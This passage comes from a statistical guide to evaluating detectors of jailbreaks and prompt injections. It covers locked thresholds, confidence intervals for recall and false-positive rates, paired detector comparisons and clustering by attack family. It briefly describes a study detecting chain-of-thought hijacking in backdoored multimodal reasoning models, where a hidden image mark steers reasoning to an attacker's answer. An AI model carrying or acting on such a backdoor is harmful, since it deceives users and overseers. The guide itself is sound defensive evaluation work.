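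Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. Compared with the median probe, this lowered the weighted test error by 0.8 points on average, though the median gain was only 0.3. Changing the probe's design had a much larger effect, lowering the error from 6.4% to 2.5%. The probe with the lowest test error was often much better than the one they picked. Reporting that probe would also have meant choosing on the test set, and with 100 probes to choose from, its low error could have been partly luck.

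They were less strict about their cascades, in which a probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. They varied the thresholds and plotted the test error for each, to show how error falls as more cases go to the language model. They argue that this is acceptable because they vary only one parameter. The depression study suggests that the bias from one parameter is small in a large sample, but the lowest point on such a curve will still slightly understate the true error.

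They also deliberately made the validation data differ from the test data. None of the ordinary prompts in the validation set involved coding, while all of those in the test set did. This keeps the threshold from fitting the test distribution and gives a more realistic estimate of how a probe performs on unfamiliar traffic. However, no order-statistic or conformal guarantee would apply, because both require calibration data that match the traffic the probe is used on.

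The hardest change was in input length. The training and validation data contained no long inputs, but the test set had harmless ones averaging more than 900,000 tokens, as well as attacks buried in large amounts of code.

| Probe | FPR, short ordinary prompts | FPR, long ordinary prompts | Missed long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averages over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention, weighted average over all tokens | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
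| MultiMax with 20 heads, highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention, highest average over 10 tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

The first three probes had similar false-positive rates on short prompts, but those rates did not predict how the probes would perform on long ones. The linear probe missed nearly all of the long attacks because a harmful request of a few dozen tokens hardly changes an average over a million. The MultiMax probe, with a threshold that suited short prompts, flagged most of the long ones because the highest score among a million harmless tokens is much higher than the highest among a few hundred. Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling probe for their further experiments. Another attention probe, trained on long inputs, did about as well, with 1.2% false positives and 1.3% misses, but cost 22 times as much to train.

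A team with a few hundred long harmless prompts could have found the MultiMax problem before the test and set a separate threshold for long inputs. The calibration set needs to contain all the common kinds of input, in roughly the proportions in which they occur in use.

### The order of operations

A locked threshold is one that the team fixes before anyone sees a test result. The steps have to come in this order:

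1. Train and validate the detector. Choose the threshold rule, the budget and the confidence level at this stage too.
2. Freeze everything that affects a score. Besides the model's weights, this includes the wording of any prompt, the length limit, the number of runs to average, and the way the system combines scores from several chunks or tool outputs.
3. Score the calibration set and work out the threshold.
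4. Lock the threshold by recording its value, whether an input has to score above it or may equal it, and the number of calibration prompts behind it.
5. Run the test set once, and report recall and the realized FPR at that threshold.

Gao stores a hash of the thresholds before opening the test data, so anyone can check later that the thresholds didn't change. Gao also keeps failed runs in the record instead of repeating them. Rerunning only the failures would let the team replace unfavorable results.

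If the company moves the threshold after a disappointing test, it needs new prompts to measure performance at the new threshold. It also needs new prompts if it lowers the threshold to gain recall because the realized FPR came out well below budget.

The team returns to step 2 after any change to the detector, because even a small update can shift the scores. Bista and colleagues advise collecting at least 1,000 fresh legitimate examples each time and scoring them with the updated detector before it goes live. In their trials with BERT and a 1% false-positive budget, the false-positive rate averaged 0.6% for calibration sets of 100 to 2,000 emails. With only 100 emails, however, the rate's standard deviation across calibration sets was 0.6 percentage points, so some thresholds gave rates well above 1%.

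## Put confidence intervals on recall and false-positive rate

The company's detector caught 180 of 200 attacks and flagged 8 of 1,000 harmless prompts at its locked threshold. Evaluators use several methods to compute confidence intervals for these two rates. The methods give nearly the same interval for 180 catches out of 200, but their results can differ greatly when a detector misses almost nothing or raises very few false alarms.

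All the formulas below treat each prompt as an independent draw. The company's attacks come in families, so the intervals for recall are probably too narrow.

### Four ways to compute an interval

Let n be the number of attacks, k the number the detector catches, p = k/n the observed recall, and z = 1.96 the multiplier for 95% confidence.

The Wald interval, also called the normal approximation, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

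p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Its coverage, the share of repeated tests in which the interval contains the true recall, approaches 95% as n grows but isn't guaranteed to be 95% at any particular n. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends standard errors of this kind for language model evaluations.

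The Wilson interval contains every possible true recall that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one. It differs from Wald in computing the standard error from the possible true value instead of the observed value. This gives

(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)

Its coverage is close to 95% on average, though it can fall somewhat lower for particular values of the true recall.

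The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called "exact", comes directly from the binomial distribution. Its lower end is the recall at which k or more catches would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the recall at which k or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. Software computes the ends as the 2.5th percentile of a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution and the 97.5th percentile of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution. The coverage is at least 95% for every true recall and every n, but the interval is usually wider than it needs to be.

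The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing the evaluator's beliefs about recall before the test. If the prior treats all values from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the distribution after the test is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. If we accept that prior, the true recall has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval, which is the statement people often want from a confidence interval.

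| Method | 180 of 200 caught | 50 of 50 caught | 8 false alarms in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 85.8% to 94.2% | 100% to 100% | 0.25% to 1.35% |
| Wilson | 85.1% to 93.4% | 92.9% to 100% | 0.41% to 1.57% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 85.0% to 93.8% | 92.9% to 100% | 0.35% to 1.57% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 85.1% to 93.4% | 93.0% to 99.95% | 0.41% to 1.57% |

For 180 of 200, the four methods differ by less than a percentage point, so the choice hardly matters.

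### When a detector catches every attack

If a detector catches 50 of 50 attacks, p(1 − p) is zero and the Wald interval has no width, which implies that 50 attacks are enough to establish perfect recall. If it catches 49 of 50, the interval runs from 94.1% to 101.9%. In any test of 14 or more attacks, the upper end exceeds 100% when the detector misses one to three of them.

When a detector catches 50 of 50 examples, the binomial distribution gives a sensible lower bound on its recall. A detector with true recall R catches all 50 with probability R^50, which is 5% when R is 0.05^(1/50), or 94.2%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that recall is at least 94.2%. This bound is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is on one side. The intervals in the table put 2.5% on each side, so the interval for 50 of 50 starts lower, at about 93%.

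A shortcut called the rule of three comes from the same calculation. If a detector misses a share M of attacks, it catches all n with probability (1 − M)^n. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − M) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small M, ln(1 − M) is close to −M, so

M ≈ 3/n

A detector that misses none of 50 attacks could still have a miss rate as high as 5.8%, and one that raises no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts could still have a false-positive rate as high as about 1%.

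Published bounds for zero events are often a little higher because they come from two-sided intervals. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems that screen prompts and answers for language models. They note that zero false alarms in 300 harmless prompts is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.3%, which is the upper end of the Wilson interval, z²/(n + z²). *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) uses the same formula to get a bound of 0.038% for 10,000 harmless inputs without a false alarm.

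The simple bootstrap, which draws 50 results at random with replacement from the original 50 and repeats this thousands of times, fails in the same way as Wald. If all 50 results are catches, every resample is too, and the interval again has no width. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* is therefore wrong to describe bootstrap intervals as robust even for accuracies near 0 or 1. Shire and Kim leave out bootstrap intervals for AUROC because these intervals are unreliable near 1.0. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, uses Wilson intervals because several of its proportions are near 0 or 1.

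### Coverage in small evaluations

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how often each kind of confidence interval contains the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1 and, for each one, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 tests.

With 100 questions, the 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse in smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals also had coverage below 95%. Wilson and Bayesian intervals had coverage close to 95% even in the smallest tests, and Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

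The simulation somewhat favoured the Bayesian method, because it drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small tests, but this problem soon disappeared as the tests grew.

The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over all true rates, and the Wald interval does worst when the true rate is near 0% or 100%. If a detector has a true recall of 99% and the test has 50 attacks, the detector catches all 50 with probability 0.99^50, or about 61%. The Wald interval is then 100% to 100%, which excludes the true recall, so the interval's actual coverage is only about 39%.

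Miller disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues less than the title of their paper suggests. Miller assumes a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that Wald works with thousands, though they deliberately avoid naming a size at which it becomes safe. For detectors, the number of prompts is a poor guide anyway, because Wald is unreliable when there are few misses or few false alarms. The company tested 1,000 harmless prompts, well over "a few hundred", but had only 8 false alarms. The upper end of the interval for its false-positive rate is 1.35% with Wald and 1.57% with the other three methods.

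### Whether 8 false alarms in 1,000 fit the budget

The Wilson interval for the company's false-positive rate is 0.4% to 1.6%. That range includes the company's 1% budget, so the test can't show whether the detector is within budget.

A company that cares only about the upper limit can use a one-sided bound, which is a little lower. The exact 95% upper bound for 8 in 1,000 is 1.44%, still over the 1% budget. To get a bound below 1% from 1,000 prompts, the company would have needed at most 4 false alarms, the same limit as for 1,000 calibration prompts. A detector with a true rate of 0.8% would meet that limit only about one time in ten. The table shows how much a larger test helps.

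| Harmless test prompts | Most false alarms that still confirm a rate below 1% | Chance of confirming it if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance if the true rate is 0.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 44% | 10% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 79% | 19% |
| 5,000 | 38 | 99% | 42% |
| 15,000 | 129 | nearly 100% | 81% |

A test needs about 2,000 harmless prompts to have a good chance of confirming that a detector meets a 1% false-positive budget if its true rate is 0.5%, and about 15,000 if its true rate is 0.8%. Harmless prompts are usually easy to collect, so testing on more of them is an alternative to setting a stricter threshold.

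Uncertainty in the false-positive rate also makes precision uncertain. If 1% of inputs are attacks, the company's 90% recall and 0.8% false-positive rate imply a precision of 53%. To get an interval, the company can draw many values of recall from Beta(181, 21) and of the false-positive rate from Beta(9, 993), compute the precision for each pair, and take the middle 95% of the results. Bowyer and colleagues use the same technique for F1, which also isn't a simple proportion. The company's interval for precision is roughly 37% to 69%. Nearly all of that width comes from estimating the false-positive rate from only 8 false alarms, so testing more attacks would barely narrow it.

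The company will probably quote its two 95% intervals together. Because they come from separate samples, the chance that both contain the true rates is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. If it wants 95% confidence in the pair, it can use a 97.5% interval for each.

### How many attacks a test needs

The next table gives the approximate number of independent attacks needed for a Wilson interval of a chosen width.

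| Recall | ±5 points | ±3 points | ±2 points | ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 380 | 1,060 | 2,400 | 9,600 |
| 90% | 140 | 390 | 870 | 3,460 |
| 95% | 83 | 215 | 470 | 1,840 |

Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many attacks. A team that doesn't know what recall to expect can plan with the 50% row, which requires the most attacks. It should also plan for the smallest group it wants to report on. If it wants to estimate recall to within 5 points for each of ten attack families, and recall is near 90%, it needs about 140 attacks per family, or 1,400 in all.

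Running the same prompts several times does not replace testing more prompts. Miller splits the variance of an average score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the randomness of the model's answers to each question. Repeated runs reduce only the second part, which is zero for a classifier that always gives a prompt the same score. If the company ran its detector five times on the same 200 attacks and entered n = 1,000 in the formula, the interval would shrink by more than half even though the company had learned nothing new. Waibl and colleagues ran their content-moderation tests five times, and accuracy varied between runs by a standard deviation of at most 0.74 points. They conclude that the number of prompts is the main limit on precision.

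The evaluator also has to decide how to handle prompts that produce no verdict. A language-model detector sometimes refuses to answer or runs out of tokens before giving one. Waibl and colleagues leave such prompts out and mark the affected rates. On one set of 199 prompt injections, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a verdict on 171 and flagged 127 of those (74.3%, Wilson interval 67.2% to 80.2%). Recall is 63.8%, below the interval, if the 28 prompts without a verdict count as misses, and 77.9% if they count as catches. The right choice depends on whether the deployed system would block a prompt that got no verdict or let it through.

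Some quantities depend on only part of the test set. Biswas measured detectors' average confidence on the attacks they missed, but reports neither the average nor its interval when there were fewer than ten misses.

### Recall at a locked threshold, and recall at a target false-positive rate

The company's interval of 85.1% to 93.4% estimates the share of attacks from this source that the detector would catch at the locked threshold. Because the threshold is fixed, the only uncertainty comes from the sample of attacks. The interval on the realized FPR estimates how often the detector would raise false alarms at the same threshold.

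"Recall at a 1% false-positive rate" is a different quantity, the recall at the threshold that exactly 1% of all harmless traffic would exceed. The evaluator has to estimate that threshold from a sample of harmless prompts, the calibration set, and another sample would have given a different threshold and therefore a different recall. Tehabsim and colleagues write both the threshold and the recall as functions of the calibration set to show this dependence. A confidence interval that treats the threshold as known will be too narrow.

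Estimating the threshold from data can make the interval much wider. The earlier detector with bell-curve scores has 75% recall at a true 1% false-positive rate. With 200 attacks and a fixed threshold, the 95% interval for recall is about ±6 points, from a standard deviation of 3.1 points. Setting the threshold from 500 harmless prompts adds sampling error with a standard deviation of about 5.3 points, which widens the interval to about ±12 points. Even with unlimited attacks, the interval would still be about ±10 points because of the sampling error from the harmless prompts.

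A bootstrap can include both sources of uncertainty:

1. Draw a new calibration set of the same size at random from the harmless calibration scores, with replacement, so that some scores appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Set the threshold on this new set by the same rule as before.
3. Draw a new set of attacks from the original attacks, also with replacement.
4. Record the share of these attacks that score above the new threshold.
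5. Repeat the first four steps 2,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded shares.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a version of this procedure in *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*. Their detector looks for reasoning that a hidden mark in an image has steered to an answer the attacker chose. They set each threshold on 50 clean reasoning traces, aiming for a 5% false-positive rate, and averaged the recall over random splits of 200 test items. To compute confidence intervals, they resampled the items 2,000 times and recalibrated the threshold each time.

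For one attack, the recall was 99.2%, with an interval from 69.7% to 100%. The test had enough attacks that a fixed threshold would have put the lower end above 95%. The AUROC for the same attack was 0.994, with an interval from 0.984 to 1.000. The recall interval is probably so much wider because the 5% threshold depends on the few highest scores among 50 clean traces. If a resample includes one unusually high clean score several times, the threshold jumps and the detector misses many more attacks. The same score has little effect on the AUROC, which averages over all the clean traces.

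Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of calibration traces from 20 to 100 and found that average recall stayed high throughout. But an operator will use only one threshold, and the lower end of 69.7% suggests how low recall could be with an unlucky one.

The procedure is less reliable when the false-positive budget is small. Resampling can't produce a harmless score higher than the highest in the sample, but new traffic can. With 500 prompts and a 1% budget, the threshold depends on about half a dozen scores, so the interval is only approximate. If the calibration and test sets are drawn from the same pool, resampling can also put copies of one item in both. Zhang and colleagues exclude such copies when they estimate the false-positive rate.

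*Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) instead holds the thresholds fixed in all 2,000 resamples and reports the realized false-positive rate (FPR) next to each recall. This is right for a claim about particular fitted rules, so it suits the company, whose threshold is locked. The company should report 90% recall at its locked threshold with a realized FPR of 0.8%, and give an interval for each. A claim of "90% recall at 1% FPR" would need the wider interval.

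### Two detectors on the same attacks

Suppose the company is considering a rival detector, B, and runs it on the same 200 attacks as its own detector, A.

| | B catches | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches | 165 | 15 | 180 |
| A misses | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Total | 172 | 28 | 200 |

Detector A's recall is 90% and detector B's is 86%. Their Wilson intervals (85.1% to 93.4% and 80.5% to 90.1%) overlap, but the overlap doesn't show whether A is better. The separate intervals don't account for both detectors having been tested on the same attacks, and an attack that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

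McNemar's test uses only the attacks on which the detectors disagree. The 165 that both caught and the 13 that both missed say nothing about which one is better. If the two had equal recall, each of the other 22 attacks would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 7, in either direction, is

2 × P(Binomial(22, 0.5) ≤ 7) ≈ 0.13

If the two detectors were equally good, a gap this large would appear in about one test in eight, so the company doesn't have much evidence that A is better.

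A common approximation compares (15 − 7)²/(15 + 7) = 2.9 with a chi-squared distribution. This gives a p-value of 0.09, noticeably lower than the one from the exact test. Waibl and colleagues use the exact test when there are fewer than 25 disagreements, as does Chandrahas (2026) in *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluation results.

If the detectors had disagreed on fewer attacks, with A catching 9 that B missed and B catching 1 that A missed, their recalls would still be 90% and 86%, and the separate intervals would be the same as above. But the p-value would be 0.02. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the two recalls alone, so a comparison should always report how many attacks each detector caught that the other missed.

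An interval on the gap tells the company more than the p-value does. With b attacks that only A caught and c that only B caught, the standard error of the gap is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error here is 2.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 8.6 points. If the company had tested A and B on separate sets of 200 attacks, the standard error would have been 3.2 points and the interval −2.4 to 10.4. Miller calls this reduction in variance "free" because pairing requires no extra data. But the formula is another normal approximation, and Bowyer and colleagues found that in small tests, paired intervals of this kind also contain the true value less often than they should, so they prefer a Bayesian version.

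Waibl and colleagues warn that a non-significant difference does not show that two systems are equivalent. The company's data are consistent with B being marginally better and with A catching eight more attacks per hundred. If the true gap is 4 points and the detectors disagree on 11% of attacks, as they did here, the company needs about 520 attacks for an 80% chance of a significant result. With separate test sets, it would need about 1,030 for each detector.

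The comparison is fair only if both detectors run at similar false-positive rates. The company should therefore also run both on the same 1,000 harmless prompts and compare their false positives in the same way.

### Many detectors, many families

At a 5% significance level, about one in 20 comparisons will be significant by chance when there are no real differences. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* tests ten models, which makes 45 possible pairs. If all ten were equally good, we would still expect about two pairs to differ significantly.

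The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. Waibl and colleagues apply it to ten pairs of systems, so they require a p-value below 0.005. Holm's method gives the same protection and detects at least as many real differences. With 45 comparisons, it requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/45, the next smallest below 0.05/44, and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among the reported ones, which may suit a first screening of many detectors.

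Chandrahas applied Holm's method to published scores of nine language models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction for all 36 pairs. One was the 0.8-point gap between the top two models, whose p-value was about 0.03 before correction. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas used an unpaired test. A paired test might have found more of the gaps significant. Detector tests are usually far smaller than MMLU, so many of the rankings they produce are probably less certain than they look.

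When a team looks for the attack family its detector handles worst, a family can look harder than the rest by chance. Suppose a detector has a true recall of 90% on each of ten families, and the team tests it on 20 attacks per family. The chance that it catches 15 or fewer in a given family is about 4%, but the chance that this happens in at least one of the ten is 36%. The 95% Wilson interval for 15 of 20 is 53% to 89%, which excludes 90% and so seems to show that the family is harder. With a Bonferroni correction for ten families, the team would use a 99.5% interval, which runs from 44% to 92% and includes 90%.

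The correction has to count every comparison the team made, including unreported ones. If a team names its main comparison before the test, such as A against B on all 200 attacks, it can test that comparison at the full 5% level and treat the rest as leads to check on new data.

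## Count independent attacks, not prompts

The intervals for recall so far treat the company's 200 attacks as independent draws, but the attacks come from 10 families of 20. A detector that catches one prompt made from a template will probably catch the next one too, since the two may differ by only a few words. Twenty prompts from one template therefore test a detector on little more than one idea.

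Suppose the company's 180 catches were spread over the families like this:

| Family | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught, out of 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 | 18 | 15 | 9 |

### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the correlation between the results on two prompts from the same family. It is also the share of the total variance that comes from differences between families. It is 0 when two prompts from one family are as independent as any other two, and 1 when the detector catches either all of a family or none of it. The usual estimate, from an analysis of variance, is 0.30 for the counts above. At 90% recall, a detector that has missed one prompt then has a 37% chance of missing another from the same family, compared with 10% for an unrelated prompt.

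To see what this does to the uncertainty, take one family of k prompts, each caught with probability p. The variance of the number caught is the sum of k variances, each p(1 − p), and k(k − 1) covariances, each ρp(1 − p). The total is

k × p(1 − p) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the same expression for a language model's repeated answers to one question. The number of prompts divided by the design effect is the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision.

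For the company, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so its 200 prompts carry about as much information as 30 independent ones. The standard error rises from 2.1 to 5.5 points. The company should also use a multiplier of 2.26 instead of 1.96, because ten families give only a rough estimate of how much families differ. The 2.26 comes from the t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of families). The interval widens from about 4 points either side to about 12.

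Adding 12 points to 90% gives more than 100%, so the Wilson formula is a better choice here as well. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, multiplies the effective sample size by (1.96/2.26)² to allow for the small number of groups, then puts the result into the Wilson formula. With this adjustment, the company's 200 attacks count as about 22, and the interval is 71% to 97%.

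In the extreme case, the detector catches every prompt in nine families and none in the tenth. Then ρ is 1, the data amount to 9 catches out of 10, and the Wilson interval runs from 60% to 98%.

Correlations like these occur in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each prompt and found a correlation of 0.258 within prompts, so its 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and questions that share a rule have a correlation of about 0.90. Its effective sample size is about 130, which raises the margin of error for a model with 75% accuracy from 1.2 to 7.5 points, and the three best models are no longer distinguishable.

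Grouping also weakens the evidence from a test with no misses. A detector that misses 1% of attacks has a 13% chance of catching all of 200 independent ones. With 10 families of 20 attacks and a correlation (ρ) of 0.3 within families, the chance is about 56% under a beta-binomial model, in which each family's recall is drawn from a beta distribution. Kaur recommends intervals from such a model and warns against entering an effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which is defined only for a whole number of independent trials. Anglin's adjusted Wilson interval also uses an effective sample size in a formula meant for independent trials, but it performed well in simulations. The evaluator can't estimate ρ from a test with no misses and has to assume a value or use one from another test.

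### Ten methods, or a sample of methods

Whether the company needs the wide interval depends on its claim. Anglin asks whether the texts in hand are a sample of those the classifier will face or all of them. The company described its population as prompts made with ten published methods, each counting equally. For that claim the ten families are fixed, so the only uncertainty is which 20 prompts are drawn from each. The standard error is then 1.8 points, and the interval is about 3.5 points either side, slightly narrower than the interval for independent draws.

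A claim about jailbreak methods in general needs the 12-point interval, and even that interval assumes the ten methods resemble a random sample. Most readers will take "catches 90% of jailbreaks" as a claim about methods in general.

### Clustered standard errors

A clustered standard error allows for correlation without a separate estimate of ρ. Score each catch as 1 and each miss as 0, write s̄ for the overall recall, and let s_ic be the score of prompt i in family c. Then

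SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² )

The inner sum is the number of catches in a family minus the number expected at the overall recall. At 90% recall, the company expects 18 catches in each family. The differences are +2 for five families, +1 for two, and 0, −3 and −9 for the other three. Their squares add up to 112, so the standard error is √112 / 200, or 5.3 points. If results within families were unrelated, the positive and negative terms would largely cancel inside each family, and the formula would give about the same standard error as the ordinary formula.

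Miller recommends this formula for language-model evaluations with related questions and applies it to results from Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H contain several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM includes each maths problem in several languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
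| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Squaring the ratio gives the design effect, so DROP's 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. RACE-H loses little precision because it has only three or four questions per passage. MGSM's ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same problem, close to the company's figure of 0.3.

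The same formula works for the gap between two detectors tested on the same attacks, with the difference between their scores in place of s. Clustering can narrow this interval as well as widen it. Detector A caught 8 more of the 200 attacks than detector B, with an ordinary standard error of 2.3 points. If A was ahead by 11 catches in one family and behind by 1 in each of three others, the clustered standard error is 5.4 points, and A's lead depends on a single family. If A was ahead by 1 in each of eight families and tied in two, the clustered standard error is 0.6 points.

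Some test sets have groups that cut across each other. If the company had wrapped the same 20 requests in each of its ten methods, results could be correlated within requests as well as within methods. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) explain how to account for both in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists. The two-way variance is the variance clustered by method plus the variance clustered by request, minus the variance clustered by their combination, which would otherwise be counted twice. Each combination here is a single prompt, so with standard errors of 5.3 points by method, 3 by request and 2.1 by prompt, the combined standard error is 5.7 points.

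### The cluster bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap replaces the formula with resampling:

1. Draw ten families at random from the ten, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the prompts of each drawn family, and repeat them if the family was drawn more than once.
3. Compute recall on this new set.
4. Repeat the first three steps 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

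For the company's counts, this gives an interval of about 78% to 98.5%. Resampling single prompts gives a narrower interval, about 86% to 94%, because it removes the correlation within families. Shire and Kim resampled single prompts to get their interval for false alarms on security-related prompts. That interval is too narrow if prompts from the same source tend to be flagged together.

*Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests how well language models recognise social engineering during a live conversation, bootstraps by resampling its 20 scenario families, each with all its variants. It uses the same draws for every model, so comparisons between models stay paired. It also warns that its intervals describe variation across families constructed for the benchmark and don't guarantee performance in deployment. Chandrahas includes a function for this kind of bootstrap in the evalci library.

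### Why ten families are too few

Both methods use the families in the test to estimate how much families differ. In the company's data, family 10 contributes 81 of the 112 in the sum of squares. Without that family, the company would have reported 95% recall with a clustered standard error of 2.6 points. A team that happens to miss the hard families will therefore report a recall estimate that is too high and looks more precise than it is.

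Resampling doesn't help, since a bootstrap can't draw a family harder than those in the test set. About 35% of the resamples leave out family 10. If the detector catches nine families entirely and misses one entirely, the cluster bootstrap interval is 70% to 100%, while the Wilson interval is 60% to 98%. If the detector caught every prompt in all ten families, the bootstrap interval would have no width.

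Anglin ran simulations with a true recall of 90%, about 30 texts per person and a within-person correlation of about 0.1. Confidence intervals calculated without accounting for the grouping of texts by person contained the true recall only about 65% of the time. Cluster bootstrap intervals contained it less than 90% of the time with fewer than 20 people, and never reached 95%, even with 50 people.

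Two corrections did much better. One is the adjusted Wilson interval. The other adds an invented group with one catch and one miss, then resamples both the groups and the texts within each drawn group. With 20 people, the second method's intervals contained the true value 94.7% of the time. When people contributed only about three texts each, resampling the texts made the intervals wider than necessary, and adding the invented group and resampling only the groups was enough.

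No number of groups guarantees that the standard methods are safe. MacKinnon and colleagues say that clustered standard errors with the t distribution can be fairly reliable with 20 groups in favourable cases and unreliable with 200 in unfavourable ones. Reliability depends most on how unequal the groups are. In one simulation they describe, with 201 groups and half of the data in just one of them, tests designed to have a 5% false positive rate had a rate of nearly 50%. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) found that with 40 groups, a bootstrap designed for 95% coverage achieved between 90.6% and 93.5%.

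MacKinnon and colleagues favour a jackknife standard error, which is calculated by leaving out each group in turn and measuring how much the estimate changes. For the company it is 5.6 points instead of 5.3, and the difference would be larger if the families varied in size. They also recommend the wild cluster bootstrap for regression models. It creates artificial data by randomly flipping the signs of whole groups' deviations from the value under test. It can be applied to an average, which is the simplest kind of regression, and with ten families software can try all 1,024 patterns of signs. But flipping signs treats deviations in both directions as equally likely, which is doubtful for recall near 100%, where a family can be 45 points below the average but only 10 above it.

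None of these corrections can tell the company about attack methods it didn't test.

### Plan for the number of families

The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of families divided by ρ, however many prompts each family has. For ten families and a correlation ρ of 0.3, the limit is 33. The table shows what different test sets would give the company at 90% recall.

| Families × prompts | Total prompts | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
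|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 20 | 200 | 30 | ±12.4 points |
| 10 × 200 | 2,000 | 33 | ±11.8 points |
| 20 × 10 | 200 | 54 | ±8.5 points |
| 40 × 5 | 200 | 91 | ±6.4 points |
| 200 × 1 | 200 | 200 | ±4.2 points |

Writing 1,800 more prompts for the same ten families would narrow the interval by about half a point, while spreading the original 200 over 40 families would nearly halve its width.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested whether a team can predict these effects before running an evaluation. The main test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems with many variants of each template. Qiu drew samples of 100 problems in four ways and measured how much a small language model's score varied between samples.

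| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of score | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about as wide in the last row as in the first, so readers of a report would have had no sign that it missed the true score half the time.

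Qiu then estimated ρ on a pilot of 15 other questions and got 0.74. With this value, the textbook design effect predicts that the standard deviation with ten templates is 2.8 times that with a hundred, but the measured ratio was 3.5. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, whereas the 100-template draws used up much of the available pool and so varied less from one draw to the next. With a correction for this, the predicted ratio was 3.49 and the measured ratio 3.52.

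The estimated ρ can also correct the intervals after the test. Qiu multiplied the width of the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect, which brought coverage on the grouped designs to between 93% and 98%. This worked even with too few groups to resample. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, a cluster bootstrap covered the true score 53% of the time when the tasks came from two repositories and never when they came from one. Intervals widened with a ρ estimated from earlier systems' results covered it 94% to 95% of the time.

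Following Qiu's method, a detector team would keep the results of every earlier test, grouped by family, and estimate ρ from them. A new pilot should include at least 15 families, none of which appear in the final test. On GSM-Symbolic, the pilot took more model calls than one evaluation, so it is worth running only if the team reuses the estimate.

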